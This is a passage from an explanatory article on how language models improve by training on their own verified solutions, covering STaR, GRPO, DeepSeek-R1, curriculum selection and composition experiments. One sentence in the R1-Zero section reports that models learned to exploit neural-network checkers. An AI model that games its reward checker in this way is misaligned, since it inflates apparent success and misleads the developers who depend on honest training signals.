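The loop stops when the model can't solve any new questions. Zelikman and colleagues got around this with a step called rationalisation. When the model gets a question wrong, the program gives it the right answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. If the reasoning reaches that answer, the program adds it to the training data without the hint. On addition, one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums to 32%, and the model could learn sums of several lengths at once. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to give answers without reasoning.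 In a further run, the researchers added longer sums to the training set, and the model then solved many sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any it had trained on.

Hints helped much less with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The loop raised the base model's score from 3.1% to 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, and hints led to usable reasoning on only 0.5% of the training questions. Knowing the answer helps only a model that can already construct most of the argument. GPT-2, an even weaker model, could not get the loop started on arithmetic.

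Checking only the final answer also lets lucky guesses through. A model that picks at random among the five options in a CommonsenseQA question is right about 20% of the time, and the reasoning it wrote before a correct guess goes into the training set regardless of quality. The method still worked well on CommonsenseQA, scoring 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained on answers alone. But when Zelikman and colleagues made the sampling more random to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came with faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. On arithmetic, the written working drifted into nonsense. Taking many samples is useful only if lucky solutions are rare or the checker can filter them out.

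### Rewarding checked answers

STaR throws away failed attempts. Reinforcement learning can use them as well, by making the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The best-known algorithm for doing this with language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes a group of G attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one in the simplest case. The attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

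$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every word in an attempt if the attempt's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The change is proportional to the size of the advantage. The values for a group of 16 attempts are as follows.

| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
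|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect. When all the attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero. (The standard deviation is then zero too, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does in its definition.) The model therefore learns only from problems that it solves on some attempts and fails on others. Training moves from easy to hard problems even when the set of problems never changes, because a problem begins to contribute once the model first solves it and stops once the model always solves it.

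GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computing time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, however, that GRPO often uses far more attempts per problem than related methods, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others. Two other terms in the objective limit how far a single update can move the policy and how far the policy can drift from a reference copy.

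GRPO differs from fine-tuning on successes in the weight w it gives each attempt. Both methods change the policy π in the direction $w\,\nabla\log\pi(\text{attempt})$, which makes an attempt more likely when w is positive. Fine-tuning on successes sets w to 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, while GRPO sets w to the advantage. For a single problem, if the attempts come from the current model, subtracting the mean reward leaves the average direction of the update the same and mainly makes it less noisy. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each problem gets.

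*DeepSeekMath* compared the methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on successes worked better with fresh attempts from the current model than with a fixed set from the starting model, and the gap appeared later in training, once the two models had grown apart. GRPO did better than both. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of learning from failures, however, because GRPO used graded scores from a trained reward model, while the fine-tuning methods used a plain right-or-wrong test. In the main experiment, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. (Researchers disagree about whether such gains are new abilities or only greater reliability.)

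DeepSeek then ran the method on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the company trained from a 671-billion-parameter base model without first showing the model any worked solutions. Each training step used 32 questions and 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Simple rules were used to compare final answers with a key, run programs against test cases and check the format. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network as the checker for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit such checkers. On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest, the average pass rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's solutions also grew much longer, and it rechecked its work and changed its approach more often.

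Unlike AlphaZero, R1-Zero has no separate search to imitate. Any exploration happens within its own written reasoning, and it is rewarded only at the end. Although both are described as self-improving, R1-Zero is closer to REINFORCE, a method that learns only from final results and that Anthony and colleagues found slower than expert iteration on Hex. R1-Zero also started from a strong base model. DeepSeek notes that the base model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

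### The flywheel claim

If a model's solutions can train a better model, the better model can solve harder problems and provide the next set of solutions. Supporters often call this a flywheel. In January 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the writer Gwern argued that much of the purpose of a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1 is to produce training data for its successor, and that each problem o1 solves "is now a training data point for an o3". A developer could take a long session in which o1 eventually found the answer, remove the dead ends, and train the next model on what remains, so that it finds such answers more quickly.

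This is expert iteration, with o1's long reasoning as the expert and the next model's immediate answers as the apprentice. Gwern compared it to AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, but acknowledged that the training might be a one-time boost unless the gains carried over to very different tasks.

The forum essay *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* argues that human-labelled data is slow to collect, so if models become good enough to replace most of it, developers can automate the later stages of training and use much more computing power for them. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the most ambitious claim, that such methods have immense potential for any task a checker can evaluate, however hard the task is for people. It also acknowledges that reliable checkers are difficult to build for tasks such as writing.

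The flywheel claim is that a model's solutions are good training material for its successor, and that each successor improves enough to solve a useful number of new problems, so the process continues. Evidence for the first part is much easier to find.

### What laboratories have documented

DeepSeek has described one full iteration of this loop. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese, so the company used R1-Zero to help make a more usable model, R1.

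1. R1-Zero attempted thousands of varied problems several times each. DeepSeek kept the readable attempts with correct answers, and another of its models tidied them up. Human annotators also rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style and checked further rewrites made by a language model.
2. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on this starting set and then trained it with GRPO.
3. The resulting model attempted a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept only correct solutions, about 600,000 in all. Roughly 395,000 were in mathematics and 211,000 in programming.
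4. DeepSeek combined these with about 200,000 examples of other tasks, fine-tuned on the whole collection, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis, noted that the exact make-up of the starting set was unknown. DeepSeek's revised paper has since described how the company produced that set.

The results show what the reused solutions were good for.

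| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |

R1 was much better at programming and at following instructions, but it was no better at mathematics overall and worse at graduate-level science. DeepSeek was mainly trying to make the model readable and broadly useful, so this isn't a fair test of whether gains grow as the loop repeats. R1 was also trained on other kinds of extra data, and the table can't separate their effects from those of the reused solutions. The paper establishes that a laboratory can build a strong model largely from solutions that its own models produced and a checker accepted, but not that a second or third round would bring further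 improvement.

OpenAI has said less about its training. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s New GPT-5 Can Write Software on Demand*, the company trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, partly on data generated by o3, much as Gwern had predicted for o1 and o3. Forward Future's *Inside GPT-5*, a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Mark Chen, describes a move towards high-quality model-generated data, especially for programming. Neither account gives the amount of data, the problems it came from, the checks it passed or how much it improved the model. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists GPT-5's training data and methods as undisclosed, beyond broad categories such as web content, "human and generated input" and reinforcement learning for reasoning. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the model's official documentation, found nothing new about training. To measure how much o3's data helped,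 an outsider would need results for a version of GPT-5 trained without it.

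## What easy and hard problems must have in common

Training on solved problems makes a solver better at the kinds of steps those solutions contain. This helps more with a harder problem when more of its steps are of the same kinds, but even one step of a different kind can matter a lot.

Suppose a solver gets each step of a problem right 90% of the time. It solves a 10-step problem with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and a 40-step problem with probability 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. The loop then trains it on short problems until each step succeeds 99% of the time. Its pass rate on the 40-step problem rises to 67%, although it has never trained on a problem that long. But if one of the 40 steps is of a kind that never came up in training and succeeds only 0.1% of the time, the pass rate is just 0.07%.

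| Problem | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, all of a practised kind | 35% | 90% |
| 40 steps, all of a practised kind | 1.5% | 67% |
| 40 steps, one of a kind never practised | 0.0016% | 0.07% |

No amount of extra practice on the short problems can raise the last figure above 0.1%. The solver could still learn the missing step from a lucky success, but it would need about 1,500 attempts on average to get one. If it made its attempts in groups of 16, as R1-Zero did, about 99 groups in 100 would contain no success, and it would learn nothing from those groups.

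The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that one wrong step ruins the solution. Real solvers often do better than calculated, because a model can correct mistakes it detects, and if its errors cluster in a few attempts, more of the others are entirely correct. They can also do worse, because a model that performs each step well in isolation may fail to combine them.

The phrase "of a practised kind" is also vague. Researchers have given it different precise definitions for labelled data, graphs and multi-step reasoning.

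### Instances with both easy and hard patterns

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, studied a process similar to the bootstrapping loop but with only one round. A weak model labels a set of instances, and a stronger model trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. The stronger model sometimes ends up more accurate than the weak one, and they investigated what kind of data makes this possible.

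In their account, an instance can contain an easy pattern, which both the weak and the strong model can use, a hard pattern, which only the strong model can learn, or both. The overlap density is the share of instances that contain both patterns. For example, a weak model that sorts film reviews might use the word "boring" as a sign of a bad review but be unable to recognise sarcasm. It would correctly label a sarcastic review that contains "boring", but could only guess at one without such a word. A stronger model could learn what sarcasm looks like from the correctly labelled reviews and then recognise it in reviews where it is the only clue.

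The number of examples available for learning the hard pattern is therefore the number of overlap instances, however large the whole dataset is. It also matters how closely these resemble the hard-only instances. Let ε be the share of hard-only instances that the weak model labels wrongly. Under certain conditions, the stronger model's error E on hard-only instances satisfies

$$E \le \varepsilon + D_h - 2c\,\varepsilon\,(1 - D_o - r)$$

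Here $D_h$ is how often the stronger model disagrees with the weak labels on hard-only instances, $D_o$ is how often it disagrees with them on correctly labelled overlap instances, and r is the share of those overlap instances on which its answer is unstable under small changes. The constant c is larger when the overlap instances have more close neighbours among the hard-only instances that the weak model got wrong. If ε = 0.5, $D_h$ = 0.4 and $D_o$ = r = 0.05, the stronger model's error is at most 18% when c = 0.8. When c = 0.4, the limit is 54%, which does not guarantee any improvement over the weak model.

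Real data isn't labeled by whether it contains easy or hard patterns, so Shin and colleagues estimated which instances contained which. They counted an instance as hard-only if the weak model had low confidence in its answer. Of the remaining instances, they counted those most similar to a hard-only instance as overlap.

In their main experiment, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5) labelled data for one with 8 billion (Llama 3) on 19 datasets. They varied the estimated share of overlap instances in the larger model's training data from 0% to 100%. In general, the larger model's advantage over the smaller one grew with this share. With too few overlap instances, the larger model could do worse than the smaller one. With plenty, it came close to a model trained on correct labels. However, in a dataset with little overlap, a high share also meant a small training set, so the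 effects of share and size are hard to separate. A simulation with known patterns gave cleaner evidence, and there the gain came mainly from hard-only instances, as the account predicts.

In the bootstrapping loop, by contrast, one solver plays both roles, and a checker removes many of the mistakes. The counterpart of an overlap instance is a problem that the solver can already solve and whose solution contains something needed to solve harder problems.

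### Shared local structure

*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) showed that larger instances of a problem may not overlap with smaller ones. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as people and their friendships, and a graph neural network is a neural network designed to process graphs of any size. Each layer updates a node's description by combining it with its neighbours' descriptions, so after d layers the description can reflect only what lies within d links of that node.

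A node's d-pattern is the information available at that node to a network with d layers. If all nodes start out alike, a node's 1-pattern is its number of links. Its 2-pattern is that number together with the numbers of links its neighbours have, and so on outwards. A network with d layers always gives the same output for two nodes with the same d-pattern. A slightly deeper network can be right about every pattern in its training data and wrong about any other, because its outputs for different patterns can be set independently.

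The correct way to count the links in a graph is to add up every node's number of links and halve the total. A network trained on graphs whose nodes have at most 20 links could learn this method, but it could equally learn one that works for those nodes and gives nonsense for a node with 21. Both methods are perfect on the training data. More generally, if every large graph contains at least one pattern absent from the small graphs, some network solves the task perfectly on the small graphs and has an arbitrarily large error on the large ones.

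This proves that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Yehudai and colleagues trained networks on random graphs with 40 to 50 nodes, where any two nodes had a 30% chance of a link, so the average node had roughly 12 to 15 links. They generated the correct answers with another network whose weights were random and fixed, so they knew that a solution for graphs of every size existed.

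With the chance of a link still at 30%, the trained networks did worse and worse on larger graphs. At 150 nodes, the average node has about 45 links, far more than in training. Lowering the chance of a link to keep the number of links per node constant greatly improved their results on larger graphs, so size itself was much less of a problem than the change in links per node. On graphs with 100 nodes, tested with chances from 5% to 50%, the error was smallest at 15%, which again gives about 15 links per node.

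On real data, the similarity between small and large graphs predicts accuracy less reliably. In a test on seven datasets, networks trained on the smaller half of the graphs were tested on the largest tenth. On five of the datasets, they were 7.3 to 15.5 points less accurate on the large graphs than on small ones. But accuracy fell by almost 10 points on a set of molecules whose small and large graphs had fairly similar patterns, and did not fall on a set of proteins where the patterns differed more. Extra training on unlabelled graphs of both sizes, in which the network learned to describe each node's surroundings, raised average accuracy on large graphs from 63.5% to 67.5%. Even hard instances that nobody has solved can therefore help a learner find some of what easy and hard problems have in common.

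### Sliding puzzles of any size

In a sliding-tile puzzle, a tile has at most four neighbours on a board of any size. MICRO-HILLARY, the 1998 program that solved the 99-puzzle after learning on small boards, made full use of this. It uses hill climbing, making any move that improves its heuristic value without looking further ahead. The heuristic guides it to fill the board row by row. It ranks states first by how many tiles are in place, then by how close the next tile is to its place, then by how close the blank is to that tile.

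When no single move improves the heuristic value, the program searches for a short sequence of moves that leads to a better state. It stores the sequence as a macro, which it can later use like an ordinary move. It practises on problems made by random walks from the goal, and the walks get longer after every problem. When 50 problems in a row produce no new macro, it moves on to a board one size larger. It stops when a new size adds no macros.

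Across 100 training runs, the program learned about 15 macros on average from 233 practice problems. The longest had 18 moves. The program usually learned one or two more macros from 5×5 boards and none from 6×6 boards. With one of these sets, it then solved random puzzles on boards up to 50×50 without getting stuck. There is a proof that a set of macros it had learned is enough for every solvable N×N puzzle, and that the program needs to try at most $288N^3-301N^2$ moves. Without macros, the program's limit also grows with N³ but is about 477 million times higher.

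Easy and hard sliding-tile puzzles overlap almost completely because the hard part doesn't grow with the board. The program gets stuck only when the blank is next to the tile it has to move, and it can always get unstuck within 18 moves.

What easy and hard problems have in common depends as much on the heuristic as on the puzzle. When the designers replaced the row-by-row heuristic with Manhattan distance, learning the 15-puzzle took about 460 times as much work. The program collected 730 macros on average instead of 14, and some were 48 moves long. Manhattan distance is better for ordinary search, but it lets the program place the tiles in any order, so each instance leads to different difficulties and a macro learned in one is rarely useful in another. With the row-by-row heuristic, every instance passes through similar situations. But a person had to supply that heuristic, and it already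 contains much of the strategy.

In the Towers of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of rings between three pegs without placing a ring on a smaller one, the hard part does grow, because each additional ring requires longer macros. MICRO-HILLARY stopped learning after seven or eight rings only because its random walks rarely moved the largest ring, and its macros were not enough for taller stacks.

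### Putting known steps together

Language models solve problems by combining steps they may have learned separately. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on single functions such as f and g, but not on the composition f(g(x)), in which the output of g becomes the input of f. The models then learned to compose functions through reinforcement learning. This skill transferred to a different task on which they had never practised composition, as long as they already knew that task's single functions. Models trained on the same data by next-word prediction showed no such transfer.

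A result in *Select and Improve* (2026) is hard to reconcile with this. The paper's problems chain together several exercises in finite-field arithmetic, and the model has to carry each result into the next exercise. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts improved the model substantially if it had first seen some worked two-part examples. Without those examples, the same training brought no improvement, even though the model could do the individual exercises.

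Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers an explanation based on two measurements of a model before the loop begins.

Primitive coverage measures whether the model can carry out each step of a solution when it is given the correct intermediate result and told what to do next. If the model performs step j correctly with probability $q_j$, the problem's coverage is the smallest of these probabilities, $\min_j q_j$, because one unreliable step can spoil a solution. Full-solution support measures whether the model ever produces a complete correct solution by itself. Experimenters estimate it with pass@k, using the largest k they can practically run.

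| | High full-solution support | Low full-solution support |
|---|---|---|
| High primitive coverage | Amplification: training makes successes more frequent | Composition-limited: the model has the steps but can't reliably join them |
| Low primitive coverage | Probably a measurement error, or a route that avoids the expected steps | Acquisition-limited: the model lacks at least one step |

Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. F turns 52817 into 28175, and G then turns that into 58175. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu first trained three small language models on different mixtures of single operations and compositions, then gave all three the same GRPO training. The table shows average pass rates on 150 unseen problems before and after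 GRPO.

| Taught before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and 100 compositions | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and 300 compositions | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F, G and 100 compositions | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F, G and 300 compositions | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

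The fourth row is the most informative. These models performed F and G almost perfectly, so multiplying the success rates of the steps would predict a pass rate near 100%, but the actual rate was zero. Passing the result of one operation to the next is itself a step, and the models had never practised it. None of the two Qwen models' 9,600 attempts at the test problems succeeded, so GRPO had no successes to reinforce. A hundred examples of composition were enough for both to start learning.

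Gemma improved in the same situation. Qu checked the logs and found that before GRPO, Gemma could already solve six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. It had solved none of the test problems. A few lucky successes on the training problems can therefore be enough for a model to improve, and a test on other problems may fail to detect them. Such successes could also explain why Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve* disagree, if the models in one study occasionally composed functions by chance and those in the other never did. None of the three experiments settles whether this happened.

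Full-solution support predicts the results in the table better than primitive coverage. After learning F and 300 compositions, the models still failed almost every test of G alone, but they used G correctly inside some complete solutions, and GRPO improved the models. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that coverage improves on predictions made from support alone. The models were also small, the task was artificial, and most real problems have no single agreed list of steps.

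If joining steps is a skill of its own, practice should include it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks also improved the single skills, while training on single skills improved composition less reliably. The learning method may also matter. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model that knew only elementary rules for rewriting symbols learned to solve unseen problems through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the model only on its own successful attempts helped early on, but the gains then levelled off.

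### Larger puzzles and unseen patterns

Longer chains and new combinations are different kinds of difficulty, and most experiments on composition mix them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated them with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target, using each number once. For example, 8, 2 and 5 can make 9 as 8 ÷ 2 + 5. Replacing the numbers with letters gives the solution's pattern, A ÷ B + C.

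The models were trained on puzzles with three and four numbers and tested on larger ones. The table shows the share of puzzles they solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (not in training) | 6 numbers (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 100% | 94% | 68% | 41% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 98% | 75% | 45% |

The models carried over a good deal to larger puzzles, but less with each added number. The larger model did only slightly better.

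To test new combinations, Park and colleagues removed every puzzle built on A/B+C and its four-number extensions, such as A/(B+C)+D, from the training data. The smaller model still learned to solve these puzzles, using the three-number pattern first and the longer ones later. The base model could already write expressions of this form, but it very rarely used them to solve the puzzles they fit, even with 512 times as many attempts as training used. Training on other patterns had therefore taught the model when to use this one. This is good evidence for recombination, but the model needed no new arithmetic operation.

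The structure of a solution affected its difficulty even when the number of steps stayed the same. For example, 1, 3, 4 and 6 make 24 as 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4). A model that writes from left to right has to write "6 ÷" before calculating the divisor. For four-number patterns whose last operation is division, the smaller model was right 61% of the time when one number came before that division sign and three came after it, as in this example. It was right 77% of the time with three before and one after, and 88% with two on each side. The steps are the same in all three cases, so a list of shared steps doesn't fully describe what easy and hard problems have in common.

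### When easy problems get in the way

Developers usually train a model on easy and hard problems together and hope that progress on the easy ones will help with the hard ones. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter model. It combined 256 hard problems, which the base model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, with easy problems that the base model solved about 30% of the time.

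Adding easy problems to the training mixture lowered the model's average pass rate on the hard problems. The rate was 13.6% after training on the hard problems alone, 8.2% with 256 easy problems added, and 2.2% with about a thousand. The share of hard problems that the model could solve also stopped rising at a lower level in the mixed run, while it kept rising in the run with hard problems only. One possible reason for the lower pass rates is that easy problems take up part of each training batch, leaving fewer attempts for the hard ones. That would explain slower progress, but it wouldn't obviously explain why progress stopped.

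A smaller experiment paired one hard problem with one of two easy problems, which were equally difficult for the base model. One closely resembled the hard problem in wording and content, as measured by a language model, and the other resembled it very little. Adding the unrelated problem almost stopped progress on the hard one. The related problem was much less harmful and may have helped slightly. The paper's main text reports that training with the related problem was slightly faster than with the hard problem alone, but a figure caption reports that it took many more steps. Either way, the two easy problems clearly had different effects, and difficulty can't explain the difference. However, the experiment used only one hard problem, so it is weak evidence about how similar two problems need to be.

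Ray interference occurs when all problems share one set of weights and training improves the model fastest where it already succeeds. Suppose a single weight controls the log-odds of solving a problem. A small increase in that weight raises the pass rate p in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.21 for a problem with a pass rate of 30%, but only about 0.001 for one with a pass rate of 0.1%, so the easy problem has about 210 times as much influence on the update. The hard problem also benefits if it needs similar reasoning, but otherwise the updates can move the model away from whatever would have solved it.

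The usual ways to encourage exploration didn't help. Rewarding the model for more varied word choices made its output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Rewarding it for pass@k, which counts a group of attempts as successful if any one succeeds, worked worse than ordinary training, since this reward still requires at least one success.

### Partial solutions as hints

Qu and colleagues had more success with hints. Their method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and asks it to continue.

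1. For each hard problem, the program tries openings of several lengths and keeps the shortest one from which the base model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, it uses a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
2. The model trains with GRPO on an equal mixture of hard problems with hints and the same problems without them.
3. GRPO updates the model only on the text that it wrote itself, so it never learns to copy the hint.

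In the example at the start of this section, a hint that covers the first 20 of 40 steps raises the pass rate from 1.5% to 12% before any training. If the unpractised step is among those 20, the hint also removes that obstacle. Random walks from the goal help with puzzles in much the same way, by starting the solver close enough to the goal to succeed.

The table shows average pass rates on the hard training problems and on two separate sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and the generally harder HMMT 2025.

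| Trained on | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard with hints | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard with hints and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

With hints, the thousand easy problems barely hindered progress on the hard ones. The easy problems still helped on AIME, whose problems are closer to them in difficulty, and hints made almost no difference there. On HMMT, hints added 3.4 points. For hard problems alone, the average pass rate improved only slightly, but the share that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 32.9% to 42.5%.

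Practice with hints can help a model solve problems without them, even though the hint supplies the opening and the model never has to produce it. Qu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model often goes back over the hint, restating and rechecking earlier steps. It therefore practises reasoning from near the start of the problem, which it can also reach unaided. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the hint, and it then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them. Hinted and unhinted attempts also seem to need to overlap for skill to transfer from one to the other.

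Hints make the loop less independent, since somebody has to supply a solution to every hard problem. Fine-tuning the model on those solutions worked far worse than using them as hints. The model's pass rate on the hard problems was 2.0%, and its AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Qu and colleagues also expect hints to fail on problems that require knowledge the model doesn't have.

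## How hard the next problems can be, and where they come from

Since GRPO learns only from groups that mix successes and failures, a problem's pass rate determines how often the model can learn from it. For a problem with pass rate p and a group of G independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

The table gives this chance for groups of 8. It also gives the average number of attempts that one success takes, which is 1/p.

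| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 10,000 |

The chance of a mixed group is also 7.7% at a pass rate of 0.99, but the model has almost nothing left to learn there. The number of attempts needed matters mainly for hard problems. At a pass rate of 0.0001, a run of 5.3 million attempts, the size of R1-Zero's, would produce only about 530 correct solutions. Larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts needed per success, because a group of 64 is about eight times as likely as a group of 8 to contain a rare success but takes eight times as many attempts.

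Researchers often treat a problem as out of a model's reach after 64 or 128 failures in a row. This test is rough, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time still has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Sets of "unsolvable" problems therefore usually include some that the model can solve occasionally.

### Choosing problems by how much success varies

In ordinary training, many attempts are at problems outside the useful range of difficulty. In *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, Foster and Foerster (2025) trained language models on MATH and the easier GSM8K. At the start of training on MATH, the model failed every attempt at nearly half the questions in a batch.

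Each question was scored by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the model's pass rate on that question. The pass rate is the chance of getting a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of a reward that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Randomly drawn MATH questions averaged 0.07.

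1. The program draws 256 questions at random.
2. The model attempts each question eight times, and the program calculates p(1 − p).
3. The model trains on the 64 questions with the highest scores.

Foster and Foerster tested this with PPO and with VinePPO, a variant that judges each step of a solution by sampling many continuations from it. With selection, the models reached the same test accuracy in about a quarter as many training steps and finished with higher accuracy. Selection quadrupled the number of attempts in PPO, but updating the model took about ten times as long as generating a batch of attempts, so each training step took only 1.27 times as long. These figures imply that selection cut training time by about two-thirds. VinePPO already samples hundreds of continuations per question, so selection added less than 10% to its sampling.

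The gains were smaller on tests from other sources. After training on MATH with VinePPO, selection raised the score on a set of college-level questions from 26.9% to 28.8% and on a set of olympiad problems from 4.1% to 4.5%.

A good selection of questions soon goes out of date. To save attempts, Foster and Foerster tried keeping the same questions for 50 steps. The model learned to solve nearly 90% of those questions and didn't improve on the others. They got the best results by selecting again at every step.

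Selection also can't supply problems that the dataset lacks. As accuracy on GSM8K approached 100%, even the highest-scoring questions had little variance left. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) note in *LILO*, a later version of this work, that people put a great deal of effort into continually producing question sets of suitable difficulty for the best models.

### A guarantee that depends on the starting pass rate

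In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) worked out how far a loop is guaranteed to get from a given starting point. They analysed fine-tuning on successes, the method STaR uses. Their argument has three steps.

1. A model with pass rate x attempts n questions once each and produces about nx correct solutions.
2. The error that comes from training on a limited number of examples shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number.
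3. The next model's pass rate is therefore, with high probability, at least

$$F(x)=1-\gamma-\frac{k}{\sqrt{nx}}$$

This leaves out a small correction for chance variation in the number of correct solutions. The constant k increases with the number of possible models training can choose between, the certainty required of the guarantee, and how unevenly the model's successes are spread across the questions. γ is the share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average.

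The formula contains a feedback loop. A better model produces more correct solutions, which make a larger training set and guarantee a better next model. To see how this plays out, set γ to 0 and k/√n to 0.2, which gives

$$F(x)=1-\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{x}}$$

The table applies this map repeatedly from four starting points.

| Starting pass rate | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
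| 4% | 0% | – | – | – |
| 5% | 11% | 38% | 68% | 76% |
| 10% | 37% | 67% | 76% | 77% |
| 90% | 79% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

If the model starts with a pass rate of 10%, its guaranteed pass rate climbs quickly and levels off at about 77%. A model that starts below about 4.4% produces too few correct solutions for any guarantee. Above 77%, the guarantee is lower than the pass rate the model already has.

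These figures are lower bounds, so a model that starts at 3% may still improve, and one that reaches 77% may go on to 95%. The value 0.2 is only an illustration. With four times as many questions per round, it would fall to 0.1, and the range of starting points from which the guarantee rises would widen to between about 1% and 89%. With a quarter as many, it would be 0.4, and the guarantee wouldn't rise from any starting point.

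The theory is of little use for problems that the model almost never solves. These problems count towards γ, and any increase in γ lowers the ceiling by the same amount.

Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of the loop on several models. For before and after these rounds, the table shows pass rates on GSM8K and on easy questions from DeepMind Mathematics, a large set of computer-generated exercises.

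| Model | GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0% → 2.7% | 18.9% → 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.4% → 13.6% | 55.9% → 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% → 30.7% | 85.1% → 92.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6% → 43.8% | 97.9% → 96.7% |

As the theory suggests, the loop failed at the extremes, where a model started at 3% or 98%. The models may differ in other ways too, so an experiment with a single model is better evidence. Liu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B find the length of the shortest path between two points in a graph, and varied the difficulty so that its initial pass rate ranged from 6% to 78%. On the easiest versions, its pass rate drifted down. On the hardest, it was unstable and sometimes fell to zero for paths of certain lengths.

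The number of questions also mattered. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 27.5% to 23.5% with 600 GSM8K questions per round, but rose to 30.7% with 2,400. Allowing up to 16 attempts at each of the 2,400 questions raised it to 32.9%.

### How far apart the levels should be

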